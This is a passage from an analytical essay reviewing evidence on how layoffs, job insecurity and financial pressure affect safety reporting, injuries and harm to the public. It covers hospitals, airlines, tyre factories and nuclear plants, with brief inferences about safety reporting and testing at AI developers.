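Economists have found a similar pattern in reports of sexual harassment. Dahl and Knepper report that anonymous Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose sharply relative to official complaints during the recession that began in 2007. People may search for many reasons, so searches are a rough measure of harassment. But searching doesn't put anyone's job at risk, so the wider gap suggests that fewer victims were willing to complain.

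### When the law forbids retaliation

More complaints do not necessarily make anyone safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) examines whether protecting people who complain also reduces injuries.

American employers have traditionally been able to fire a worker for any reason. Courts in many states made an exception for workers fired for doing something that public policy protects. Only California had this exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. From 1973 it could cover claiming compensation for an injury, and from 1981 it could cover whistleblowing. Workers who won their cases could receive punitive damages on top of lost pay, so firing someone for complaining became potentially very expensive.

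Workers had good reason to want protection. In a 1990 government report that Johnson and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of the safety regulator's inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

States adopted the exception in different years, so Johnson and colleagues could compare the change in injuries in a state that had just adopted it with the change over the same period in states that had not. They counted the inspections that the federal regulator has to make when an accident kills someone or puts at least three workers in hospital, so they did not need workers to report their own injuries. As a check, they used a separate count of deaths at work.

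Serious accidents per worker fell by about 13% in states that adopted the exception, and the drop in deaths was almost the same. Different versions of the analysis gave reductions of 11% to 13%. The spread of the exception accounts for an estimated 14% of the fall in the US workplace death rate between 1980 and 1994.

We can attribute this fall to the exception only if injuries in the adopting states would otherwise have changed as they did in other states. There are good reasons to believe they would have. Judges could create the exception only when a suitable case reached them, so its timing was partly accidental. Injury rates in the adopting states had not begun to diverge from those elsewhere in the years before adoption, and most of the fall came in the year after it. Johnson and colleagues also found no link between the exception and fatal injuries outside work, which might also have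 fallen if those states had been growing safer in general.

It is less clear how the exception prevented injuries. Johnson and colleagues think that employers removed hazards because they expected more claims and complaints. Their evidence is that, outside construction, the violations inspectors found on planned visits became 13.5% less serious. But that figure comes from the analysis with the most statistical controls, and the simplest analysis shows almost no change. The stronger evidence is that injuries fell considerably more in unionised workplaces, where employers had more reason to expect claims and complaints because unions help their members make them.

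Ordinary state laws against retaliation had less effect. Whistleblower laws were associated with about 8% fewer serious accidents in the simplest analysis, but the result varied with the method, and laws that protected compensation claims had no detectable effect. Laws that allowed punitive damages reduced injuries more than laws without them, so the size of the penalty probably matters. The same may be true of laws that protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

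These results concern the threat of being fired for a complaint, which differs from the threat of a layoff, but the two can overlap. A company laying off 50 people can include someone who complains a lot, and she will find it hard to prove that her complaints were the reason. The Austrian workers who had reported accidents may have lost their jobs this way. Legal protection against retaliation may therefore reassure people less during layoffs than at other times.

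### Pilots who do not report fatigue

An injured factory worker who says nothing mostly endangers himself and a few colleagues. A pilot who hides exhaustion endangers everyone on the plane.

Jorens, Gillis and colleagues at Ghent University surveyed European aircrew about their contracts for *Atypical Forms of Aircrew Employment in the European Aviation Industry* (2015) and received 6,633 responses. More than one pilot in six had an "atypical" arrangement, according to *Potential Safety Impacts*, a summary by the German pilots' union, Vereinigung Cockpit. These pilots worked through an agency, were self-employed or had contracts that guaranteed no minimum pay. A pilot without guaranteed pay may lose a day's income by reporting that she is too tired to fly, and may worry that the airline will offer her fewer flights.

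Jorens and Valcke (2025), in *UGent 2.0*, returned to the subject with a 2024 survey. Nearly 7,000 pilots and cabin crew from more than 100 airlines took part, according to *EU study highlights aviation safety concerns linked to regulatory and social gaps*, by the European Transport Safety Council. Between 35% and 45% said they avoided reporting fatigue or health problems because they feared for their careers. More than 40% said their contract influenced their ability to make critical safety decisions, and over 10% said they did not report safety incidents at all. Crew on atypical contracts felt less secure and were less willing to report fatigue or safety risks.

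Only a little over one in ten of the crew had atypical contracts, so even if all of them kept quiet about fatigue or illness, most of the people who did so must have had ordinary contracts. A permanent contract evidently does not remove the fear of speaking up. *New EU study warns* (2025), from the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), similarly describes insecurity, fatigue and stress as widespread across the aviation workforce.

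These percentages may be too high for aircrew in general. Unions and an employers' association helped distribute the survey, and people with complaints may have been keener to answer it. Fear for a career is also broader than fear of a layoff, since a pilot who reports an illness can lose the medical certificate she needs to fly. The difference between types of contract is hard to interpret because atypical contracts are common at low-cost airlines, which may discourage reporting among all their staff.

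Some pilots may stay silent because they think reporting is useless. In a survey by the London School of Economics and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, 51% of pilots said their airline did not take fatigue seriously (LSE, *Half of airline pilots report fatigue which could jeopardise passenger safety*, 2016). *How safe is Europe's ultra-safe aviation industry?*, by the European pilots' association, notes that pilots on atypical contracts had a more negative view of their airline's safety culture than their colleagues did. Job security alone would not persuade pilots who think reporting is useless to report more, because they would also need to see their airline act on reports.

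### Nurses who report more errors

Hospitals provide the best-known example of a misleading safety record. Amy Edmondson, an organisational psychologist, studied medication errors in eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships, but the units that nurses rated more highly had higher recorded error rates.

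Edmondson suspected that nurses in the well-led units were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or how the nurses had rated their units, then observed the units and interviewed staff. Nurses in some units discussed errors openly and saw them as a normal part of complicated work, while nurses in others expected blame and kept mistakes to themselves. The more open units generally had more recorded errors.

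The second researcher's observations suggest that the well-led units probably reported more errors because they were more open about them. But the study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. The well-led units could have made more, for instance because their patients were sicker.

Edmondson studied fear of blame, not fear of layoffs. The two are probably connected, because blame is more dangerous for a nurse who thinks her manager will soon decide whom to keep. This is an inference, but if it is right, a good manager could protect reporting somewhat even when jobs are at risk.

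AI developers' own records are also hard to interpret. If employees report fewer cases of worrying model behaviour after a layoff, the models may have improved, or the employees may have become more cautious about what they say. Developers have no equivalent of the fatal accidents that let economists check the official figures. They could create a partial one by automatically searching their logs for worrying behaviour and calculating the share of those cases that employees had also reported. If that share fell after a layoff while employees had as much opportunity to notice problems as before, they would probably be reporting less of what they noticed.

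## Are more workers injured after layoffs?

The evidence that injuries rise after layoffs is weak. They should rise if workers who fear for their jobs follow safety rules a little less closely and fewer people remain to do the same work. Workers' health usually gets worse when their employer cuts jobs, but few studies have counted injuries, and one of the most careful found that recorded injuries fell slightly during layoffs.

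### What the large reviews counted

Bohle, Quinlan and Mayhew (2001), in *The Health and Safety Effects of Job Insecurity*, reviewed 68 studies of job insecurity, downsizing and restructuring from 12 countries. Sixty of the studies (88%) found that workers' health or safety was worse on at least one measure, five found no effect or an improvement, and three were unclear. Quinlan and Bohle (2009), in *Overstretched and unreciprocated commitment*, repeated the review, filtered out weaker studies, and found poorer outcomes in 73 of 86 studies (85%).

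These percentages show how many studies found harm, not how much harm they found. A study in which injuries doubled counts the same as one in which workers slept slightly worse. Studies with many measures are also more likely to find harm by chance. If a study has ten unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

Job insecurity very probably harms workers in some way, because chance alone would not produce 60 such results in 68 studies, and 40 of the studies followed workers over time. But Bohle and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the studies' methods and measures differed too much.

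Most of the 68 studies measured outcomes other than injuries, such as anxiety, blood pressure or sick leave. Only about five measured work injuries or injury claims, and Bohle and colleagues report mixed results for those.

The largest increase was among nurses in Minnesota. Between 1990 and 1994 the workforce shrank by 10% while the number of injuries rose by 65%, so injuries per worker rose by about 84%. But the researchers tracked injuries and staff numbers over time and didn't compare employers that cut jobs with employers that didn't, so better record-keeping or sicker patients could explain part of the rise.

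Other researchers matched 121 Minnesota firms with 5,125 compensation claims. Firms that had recently downsized had longer claims, but not more of them. Their workers may have stopped claiming for minor injuries, or injured workers may have been less eager to return to a job that no longer looked secure.

In a study of manufacturing workers, those who had been laid off and rehired reported more injuries, perhaps because they came back to unfamiliar tasks. The remaining two studies provide little evidence on whether work became more dangerous. In one, only 25% of people with work-related muscle and joint problems said they had claimed compensation. The other collected injury records at nuclear plants, but the review gives only its results for mental health and medical symptoms.

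Two more studies counted patients' assaults on hospital staff. Assaults rose fourfold as hospitals in the Baltimore area shrank by half, but fell by 63% at a state hospital that was downsizing. In Baltimore, specialist wards had closed and the more difficult patients had moved to general wards. Bohle and colleagues think the state hospital's better result is partly explained by a different pattern of ward closures and a programme to deal with assaults. The choice of what to cut may therefore matter as much as the number of jobs lost.

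### Layoffs at aluminium plants

A better test is to compare workplaces that cut jobs with similar ones that did not. *Layoffs and the mental health and safety of remaining workers* (Elser, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2019) does this with records from 2003 to 2013 for 30 American plants owned by one aluminium manufacturer. The researchers counted a layoff whenever a plant's hourly workforce shrank by at least 20% in three months. They found seven such events, mostly in 2009, at eight plants.

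For each layoff, the study compared injuries among workers who stayed employed for the whole three months with injuries among the same workers in the same months a year earlier. It then subtracted the change over the same period at plants without layoffs. For example, if injuries fell by ten per 1,000 workers at the plants with layoffs and by four at the others, the estimated effect of the layoffs would be a fall of six per 1,000. The study covered 15,502 workers, 4,158 of them at plants with layoffs.

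| Per 1,000 workers in three months | Average | Change during layoffs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded injuries | 37.6 | −6 | −13 to +1 |
| Outpatient visits for mental health | 28.7 | +10 | +3 to +17 |
| Prescriptions for antidepressants, sleep aids, anxiety drugs or opioids | 144.7 | +14 | −0.6 to +27 |
| Opioid prescriptions alone | not given | +16 | +5 to +27 |

The fall in recorded injuries is about 16% of the average. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to a 3% rise, so the fall may be due to chance, although Elser and colleagues call it statistically significant at one point. A large rise in recorded injuries is very unlikely.

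Elser and colleagues had expected more injuries. They suggest that workers may have become more careful, or may have had more injuries but not reported them. Another possibility is that there was less work to do. Most of the layoffs came at the height of a recession, and a plant that lays off a fifth of its workers has probably lost orders. The plants that kept their staff may have lost fewer orders, in which case comparing the two groups would not remove this effect.

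The rise in opioid prescriptions is some evidence that workers hid injuries and then sought treatment for the pain. But prescriptions rose by 16 per 1,000 workers, while recorded injuries fell by only 6, and some of the recorded injuries needed only first aid. Hidden injuries could explain most of the extra prescriptions only if actual injuries had risen considerably. Workers may instead have stocked up in case they lost their health insurance, or taken opioids because they were distressed.

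The study covers only the three months in which each layoff took place, so it would miss later accidents caused by neglected maintenance or lost experience. The workers at the other plants had the same employer and may have feared for their own jobs, which would make the estimated differences too small.

A newer Austrian study followed the remaining staff for longer, but measured their health rather than their accidents. *The health externalities of downsizing* (Ahammer, Grübl and Winter-Ebmer, 2020) used health insurance records from Upper Austria. People who keep their jobs in a layoff may be healthier than average, so the researchers compared them with people who would keep their jobs in a similar layoff about two or three years later. Over the first year and a half, the remaining staff's days in hospital rose by 12.4% and their prescriptions by 2.4%.

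Fear of losing a job seems to explain this better than a heavier workload does. The effects were larger where unemployment was high and among workers whose spouses earned little, for whom losing a job would be worse. They were also somewhat stronger after smaller layoffs, which leave less work to redistribute, according to a VoxEU column about the study.

Ahammer and colleagues found that sick leave among the remaining staff rose by up to 18% per quarter. This suggests that frightened workers do not hide every health problem, though they may find it safer to call in sick than to report a workplace injury.

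### Why recorded injuries fall in recessions

Recorded injuries also tend to fall in recessions, when layoffs are common. Under-reporting may explain only part of the fall, since firms also employ fewer inexperienced people in recessions and may work their staff less hard.

The loss of inexperienced staff probably explains little of the fall in recorded accidents during recessions. In the EU in 1998, workers with less than two years in their jobs were 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely to have an accident as the average worker, according to Boone and van Ours. If these workers made up a fifth of the workforce and a recession halved their share, the average accident rate would fall by only about 3%. Recorded non-fatal accidents fall by 20% when unemployment doubles.

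Slower work could have a larger effect. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied American metal mines, using short-term changes in world metal prices to identify periods of high demand. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety regulations both rose substantially. The rise in breaches suggests that safety itself got worse, not just that more injuries were reported. Mines should therefore be safer when demand is low. Boone and van Ours found no link between working hours and accidents in their main data, but did find one in a smaller set of European figures that used common definitions.

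Deaths at work hardly change with unemployment, which suggests that injuries are under-reported. Although deaths are rare, Boone and van Ours found that they increased when a larger share of a country's workers were in manufacturing and construction, so the figures do reflect changes in danger.

They also found that as unemployment rose, recorded non-fatal accidents fell more steeply in countries with low unemployment benefits. This fits the reporting explanation, as does the rise in American safety complaints after benefits increased. Changes in reporting probably explain much of the fall across countries, while slower work may matter more in industries such as mining.

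In 2006, Boone and van Ours concluded that recessions do not make work safer, and that safety auditors should encourage people to report minor accidents when unemployment is high. In 2011, Boone and colleagues went further, concluding that recessions are bad for safety because firms do not fix hazards that nobody tells them about. They drew this conclusion from a theoretical model. Their Austrian data measure how many accidents workers reported, but not how much firms spent on prevention or whether more people got hurt later.

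Evidence from recessions is also an imperfect guide to layoffs. In a recession, the firms that cut jobs usually have less work to do. A firm that cuts jobs while demand is strong, perhaps to raise its profits, gives its remaining staff more work, so they lose any benefit from a slower pace. Recession figures would then make layoffs look safer than they are. An AI developer that cuts or reassigns staff while hurrying to release new models is more like a mine that cuts jobs when it is busy than a factory that cuts them when orders fall, though this is an inference from very different work.

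### When money is short

Firms that are short of money tend to have more injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rise with a firm's debt. They also found that injury rates rise after a firm's cash flow drops unexpectedly and fall after it improves unexpectedly.

In an earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between workplaces, such as more dangerous machinery, cannot explain the link between debt and injuries. Changes in cash flow mattered most at heavily indebted firms. Cohn and Wardlaw think firms without enough money cut back on activities that make work safer.

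Similarly, Charles and colleagues found that higher metal prices led to more injuries in mines overall, but changes that brought in cash without making extra production more profitable led to fewer. A fall in demand can therefore improve safety by giving firms less reason to rush, but also harm it by leaving them less money for safety. Which effect is larger may depend on how close the firm is to running out of cash.

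Managers may also neglect safety to reach a profit target. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found more injuries at firms that met or only just beat analysts' earnings forecasts. These firms are more likely than others to have strained to reach the forecast, and cutting safety is tempting because outsiders cannot easily see the cuts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell at companies after private-equity firms bought them, and attribute this to less pressure for short-term results.

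When a firm breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain influence over its decisions and may push it to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that this intervention leads to more injuries and illnesses at work.

This research is good evidence that financial pressure raises injuries, but it does not separate the effect of layoffs from the effects of other things a firm may do when it needs cash, such as postponing repairs. To do that, researchers would need to compare firms under similar pressure, some of which cut jobs while others cut dividends, pay or investment.

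Safety at AI developers may suffer even if nobody loses a job. Outsiders can rarely tell how much effort a developer put into testing a model, just as they rarely know how much a factory spends on preventing accidents. A developer that needs to save money or meet a deadline could therefore cut testing without announcing any layoffs. This is an inference from other industries, and no measurement of AI developers supports it yet.

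### How much under-reporting could hide

Recorded injuries at the aluminium plants fell by about 16% after the layoffs, but more injuries may have gone unrecorded. A rough calculation shows how many, if workers had reported 60% of their injuries before the layoffs. If actual injuries did not change, the share reported must have fallen to about 50%. If actual injuries rose by a quarter, it must have fallen to about 40%, and if they rose by half, to about 34%.

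How much reporting fell is unknown. Recorded accidents fall by 20% when unemployment doubles, which is a possible guide if that fall is entirely due to reporting. If reporting at the aluminium plants fell by the same proportion, actual injuries rose by about 5%. Given the confidence interval on recorded injuries, the change could be anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 28%.

Boone and colleagues found no detectable change in severe accidents, which workers can rarely hide, when job losses rose at the Austrian factories they studied. But those were ordinary fluctuations in job losses, and losing a fifth of its workers at once could affect a plant much more.

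The best evidence is therefore compatible with either a moderate rise in actual injuries during large layoffs or no rise. Injuries probably did not double at the aluminium plants, because that would mean workers had stopped reporting about half or more of the injuries they once would have. Neither the American nor the Austrian figures show what happens a year or two later, when a plant may start to have problems because it lost the workers who knew its machines best.

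## Are patients, passengers and the public harmed when staff are cut?

Cutting staff can harm patients, passengers and the public, but it does not always do so. The best evidence on both sides comes from the United States. Emergency patients became more likely to die after new owners cut staff and pay at hospitals, but safety did not get measurably worse after new owners cut staff at nuclear plants.

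Findings about injured workers could understate the danger to everyone else. A factory worker who skips a safety step mostly endangers himself, but a nurse or an AI tester who skips a check endangers other people, who did not choose the shortcut and usually cannot see it. Companies also bear only part of the losses when they harm outsiders, and how much they bear depends on courts, customers and regulators.

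Research on patients and passengers does have one advantage. Deaths and plane crashes are hard to hide, so under-reporting distorts these figures less.

### Nurses with more patients

Linda Aiken and colleagues (2014) studied deaths among surgical patients in nine European countries. The odds that a patient would die within 30 days of admission were 7% higher for each additional patient per nurse. If 100 of every 10,000 patients die in hospitals where each nurse has six patients, about 107 would die where each nurse has seven, and about 114 where each has eight.

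The study was part of a larger project that collected data from more than 33,000 nurses in 500 hospitals. Sermeus (2016) reports in *Understanding the role of nurses in patient safety* that one nurse in four said they did not have time to watch their patients properly. A nurse with too many patients may miss the first signs that one of them is getting worse. Staff who monitor AI models may face a similar problem, because they also have to notice rare warning signs among mostly normal activity, but nobody has measured this.

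Each 10% increase in nurses with a bachelor's degree was also associated with 7% lower odds of patient death. If the link is causal, a hospital could put patients at risk by replacing these nurses with cheaper, less educated ones, even if the number of nurses stayed the same.

But the study compared different hospitals rather than following hospitals as they changed their staffing. Such a comparison can show that more patients die where there are fewer nurses per patient, and researchers can allow for how old and ill the patients were. They still cannot be sure that hiring another nurse would save lives, because a hospital short of nurses may also be short of doctors, equipment or money. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate its effect for this reason.

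Most research on hospital staffing also has the weakness of looking at a single point in time. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals*, a review of research on staffing across several professions, covered 12 studies, ten of which had this design.

Having few staff is also different from cutting staff. A hospital may have had too few nurses for 20 years without any of them fearing a layoff. Researchers need to observe hospitals before and after cuts to learn what the cuts do.

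### Hospitals before and after a takeover

Private equity firms buy companies with money from investors and lenders, and the companies usually have to repay the loans. When these firms buy hospitals, they often cut staff to make a profit. They have bought hundreds of American hospitals, so researchers can compare those hospitals with similar ones that the firms did not buy.

Sneha Kannan, Joseph Dov Bruch and Zirui Song made such a comparison in 2023 for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* reports that harmful events such as falls and infections rose by 25.4% relative to other hospitals after the purchases.

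In September 2025, Kannan, Song and others published a study that measured staffing as well as deaths. They compared 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar hospitals, using Medicare records from 2009 to 2019. The bought hospitals cut their full-time staff by 11.6% and their spending on salaries by 16.6%, relative to the others. Spending on salaries fell by 18% in emergency departments and by 16% in intensive care.

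Before private equity firms bought the hospitals, 52 patients died for every 10,000 emergency visits. Afterwards, there were seven more deaths per 10,000 visits than the trend at comparison hospitals would predict, a rise of 13%. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* reports that the researchers consider cuts to staff and pay the likely explanation. Medical Economics' *Study less staff greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments* reports that deaths fell at the comparison hospitals, so some of the gap comes from that improvement.

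The study's findings probably don't reflect private equity firms buying hospitals that were already in decline, because Song and colleagues found in 2024 that the firms tend to choose hospitals in good financial health, which can carry more debt. A more serious objection is that the study cannot separate the effect of having fewer staff from the effects of the many other changes new owners make, which may include replacing managers, dropping services or buying cheaper supplies.

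The intensive care results also complicate the explanation. Salaries there fell almost as much as in emergency departments, but deaths did not differ significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The hospitals bought by private equity sent more patients elsewhere, particularly sicker ones, and kept patients in intensive care for less time. They may have avoided some deaths in intensive care by treating fewer of the most difficult cases.

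The harm may take years to build up. After private equity firms bought hospitals, patients' ratings of their care worsened each year relative to ratings at other hospitals, according to BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025).

Other studies did not find harm to patients. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, a study of more than 21 million Medicare patients with five acute conditions, found that the 30-day death rate among heart attack patients fell by 1.4 percentage points after private equity firms bought hospitals. There was no significant difference for the other four conditions. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private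 equity firms bought family doctors' practices.

Private equity ownership is therefore not harmful everywhere. The 2025 study is still the most relevant to layoffs, because it measured both the cuts and the deaths in the same hospitals. Song suggests that emergency and intensive care are especially vulnerable because they depend on bedside staff, so cutting staff often reduces the capacity to look after patients.

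### Mid Staffordshire

The best-known British case is Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, part of the National Health Service (NHS). Robert Francis, a senior lawyer, led two inquiries into failures of care there between 2005 and 2009. The second heard evidence from more than 250 witnesses. In *Press Statement*, Francis described "appalling and unnecessary suffering of hundreds of people" and blamed a system that put cost control ahead of patients' safety.

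The trust that ran Stafford Hospital faced a financial crisis at the end of the 2006–07 budget year and had to save £10 million, so it set out to reduce its workforce. Managers set the budget and then told departments to find cuts to fit it. Public Finance's *Trust board slammed for Stafford Hospital's 'shocking' care failings* reports that the first inquiry found there might have been other ways to save the money and that the trust should have involved its staff. The board also reorganised the wards under an untested scheme and kept ignoring staff who raised concerns.

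The trust was also applying for foundation status, which would give it more independence from the government, and needed healthy finances to get it. It already knew it was short of skilled nurses. But its review of the shortage went slowly because the application took priority, according to HFMA, an association for NHS finance staff, in its summary of the second inquiry. Francis called it "remarkable" how little attention anyone had paid to the effect of the proposed savings.

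Some staff spoke up and the board ignored them, while local doctors were slow to raise concerns. People who see their colleagues ignored may well conclude that speaking up is useless, as some European pilots seem to have concluded about reporting fatigue. Fear may also have kept people quiet. Ten years after the first inquiry, Francis still worried that NHS staff were too scared to speak up (Lintern, 2020, *Mid Staffs scandal*).

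The case shows that a large organisation that is already short of staff can cut more and ignore warnings from those who remain. It cannot show how many patients the cuts harmed. The nursing shortage and the board's indifference could have harmed patients even without the savings programme, and Francis did not compare Stafford with hospitals that made similar cuts without a scandal.

### Airlines that are short of money

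Research on airlines mostly concerns profits, not layoffs. Like the research on indebted firms, it cannot separate the effect of staff cuts from the effect of other savings, such as spending less on training, maintenance and new aircraft.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as

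expected accidents = number of flights × accident rate per flight

and let the accident rate vary with the airline's profit margin in the previous year. She also allowed for the average length of its flights, its experience, how many of its flights were international, and whether it flew in Alaska, where conditions are harsher. She used the previous year's profits because a crash is expensive, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident.

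Rose found that airlines with lower profits had more accidents the following year. The link was strongest among small and midsize airlines. Rose suggested regulators could use the finding to decide which airlines to inspect.

Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, but they could easily have missed a real one. In Rose's data, airlines had about three accidents per million flights in the early 1980s. If an airline cut corners and its risk rose by a fifth, it would expect 3.6 accidents over a million flights. But an airline whose risk had not changed would have four or more about 35% of the time by chance, so researchers need a very large number of flights to tell the two airlines apart.

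Researchers can get more data by also counting incidents, which are dangerous events without deaths, serious injuries or major damage. Incidents were almost 30 times as common as accidents. But airlines have more freedom to decide whether to report them, and a careful airline may report more, as the well-led hospital units did with medication errors. Rose therefore relied mainly on accidents and used incidents as a second test, which also linked low profits to lower safety.

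Later research mostly agrees that airlines' finances are linked to their safety, but not on how. In 2004, Noronha and Singal used airlines' credit ratings and reached a conclusion similar to Rose's. But Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, and had the most accidents when profits were close to it. For every 10% that an airline was away from its target in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely, according to the university. The pattern also held for 5,829 incidents, according to *Study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* (2011).

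If Madsen is right, the most dangerous airline is one that can still reach its target by saving a little more money. This resembles the finding that workers suffer more injuries at firms that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Madsen's pattern conflicts with the simpler idea that an airline becomes more dangerous the more money it loses. The two airline studies covered different periods and measured financial performance differently, so both patterns could be real.

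*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) examined the whole American airline industry month by month and found that accidents and incidents rose with fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. It then tested two possible explanations, that managers save on safety and that worried and stressed employees make more mistakes. It measured managers' decisions by breaches of health and safety rules, and how staff felt by their online reviews of their airlines. The results favoured the explanation that managers save on safety.

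This is weak evidence that spending cuts endanger passengers more than employees' anxiety does. Online reviews are a poor measure of how much pilots or mechanics fear losing their jobs, and employees' satisfaction doesn't reliably show how secure their jobs are.

Airline managers may be able to save money on safety. In a 1997 paper that Stamolampros cites, Dionne and colleagues argue that accidents are too rare, and cost airlines too little, to stop managers from lowering safety standards. By one estimate, an airline loses an average of about 1% of its stock market value from a crash, far less than the cost to everyone affected.

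### Tyres made during a labour dispute

In August 2000, Bridgestone/Firestone and Ford announced the recall of 14.4 million tyres because the tread on some of them could suddenly come off and cause a blowout. Many of the tyres came from a factory in Decatur, Illinois, where a bitter labour dispute had lasted from 1994 to 1996.

The dispute began when the company demanded that workers move from eight-hour shifts to 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night. The workers went on strike, and the company hired replacements at 30% less pay. By May 1995 the factory employed 1,048 replacement workers and 371 regular workers who had crossed the picket line. The union then gave up the strike, and by 1996 returning strikers made up most of the workforce.

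*Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2004) compares failure records for tyres made in Decatur during the labour dispute with records for tyres made there before and after it, and at the company's other factories. NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* reports that one type of tyre made in Decatur during the dispute was about 15 times as likely to lead to a compensation claim against the company as tyres from other factories. Krueger and Mas estimate that the additional defects killed more than 40 people, and that the number would have more than doubled without the recall.

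The company partly blamed the design of the Ford Explorer, the car that used most of the tyres, and Ford's advice to keep the tyre pressure low. Neither explains why tyres from one factory and one period were worse than the same models from elsewhere. When the company's engineers tested tyres under controlled speed, load and pressure, those made in Decatur during the dispute also did worse.

Inexperienced replacement workers do not explain the timing of the defects. Defects were especially common in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and the regular workers were still in their jobs. They were common again in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. Krueger and Mas think that people work more carefully when they feel their employer treats them well. The field experiment in which workers produced less after seeing their employer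 treat colleagues unfairly supports this explanation.

Resentment was probably not the only cause. The 12-hour shifts may have tired people, though fatigue would not explain the defects that appeared before the strike. The two groups of workers may also have refused to help one another. A strike also differs from a layoff, even if many of these workers had good reason to fear for their jobs.

The case still matters for layoffs because the workers who made the worst tyres included experienced people who knew how to make good ones. It also shows that such harm can stay hidden for years, since the company announced the recall more than four years after the worst months at the factory. If AI developers treated their testers badly, the effects could also stay hidden, because a poorly tested model may look as good as a well-tested one until it fails or someone misuses it. This is an inference from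 a very different product.

### Nuclear plants that cut staff without becoming less safe

American nuclear plants provide the strongest evidence that an owner can cut staff without endangering the public. Until the late 1990s, all of the country's reactors belonged to electricity companies whose prices were set by regulators to cover their costs. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 reactors went to owners that sold electricity at market prices and kept the profits. Many people feared that these owners would spend less on safety.

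Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed under price regulation. The reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and their workers were exposed to less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because these events are rare, but safety clearly did not get drastically worse, even though the reactors were also producing about 10% more electricity.

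The new owners seem to have cut staff. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found employment figures for six of the plants that changed owners. Staffing at those six fell by 18% on average between the late 1990s and 2002, compared with about 6.5% at 24 plants that did not change owners. Six plants are too few for a firm conclusion, and the figures from before and after the sales came from different sources.

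The plants may have had more staff than they needed. A regulated company could pass its wage bill on to customers, so it had little reason to save on labour. Employment at gas-fired power plants was 30% to 70% lower after they moved to owners that had to compete, according to estimates in *Restructuring, Ownership and Efficiency* (Shanefelter, 2008). The cuts at nuclear plants appear to have been smaller. Shanefelter notes that safety regulations affect how many people a nuclear plant employs, which may have stopped the new owners from cutting as deeply.

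The cost of a shutdown gave the owners another reason to be careful and keep the staff who prevent breakdowns, even if they cared only about money. Davis and Wolfram calculate that a typical plant with two reactors earns about $120,000 an hour when running, almost all of it profit. They estimate that an owner who cut the wage bill by 15 percentage points more than a regulated company would save about $12 million a year. The plant would lose that much in about 100 hours of shutdown.

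This reasoning depends on the regulator. Some dangerous faults shut a reactor down automatically, but an owner might keep running a plant with worn pipes or poorly trained operators unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped it. In the late 1990s the commission's inspectors found dozens of problems at several reactors, and ten reactors were out of service for a year or more. The industry also pays for its own monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Wolak and Taylor consider one reason for the industry's safety record.

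Those long shutdowns could also explain the improvement. Seven of the ten reactors later changed owners, so some may have become safer because of repairs that the regulator had already demanded. Davis and Wolfram found that the increase in electricity production remained when they left these reactors out, but this does not show whether the safety improvement would remain too.

The gains in safety may also be smaller than Hausman first estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of her analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. The estimated fall in emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results cast doubt on the improvement but don't show that safety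 got worse. In their 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram could rule out an increase of more than 5% in emergency shutdowns.

None of these figures directly measures the risk of a catastrophe. Small failures probably become more common as a disaster becomes more likely, but a plant could have fewer small failures and still be less prepared for a very unusual accident. Hausman (2014) points out that the law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophic accident, so owners have too little reason to prevent one. She adds that her result might not hold under a weaker regulator, or at a plant that is about to close and has no future profits to protect.

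The financial incentives differ sharply between these industries. A nuclear plant that breaks down stops earning money immediately, but an airline can postpone maintenance for months without a crash, and the tyre company sold defective tyres for years before it had to recall them. Staff cuts are probably most dangerous where a company can keep selling an unsafe product for a long time.

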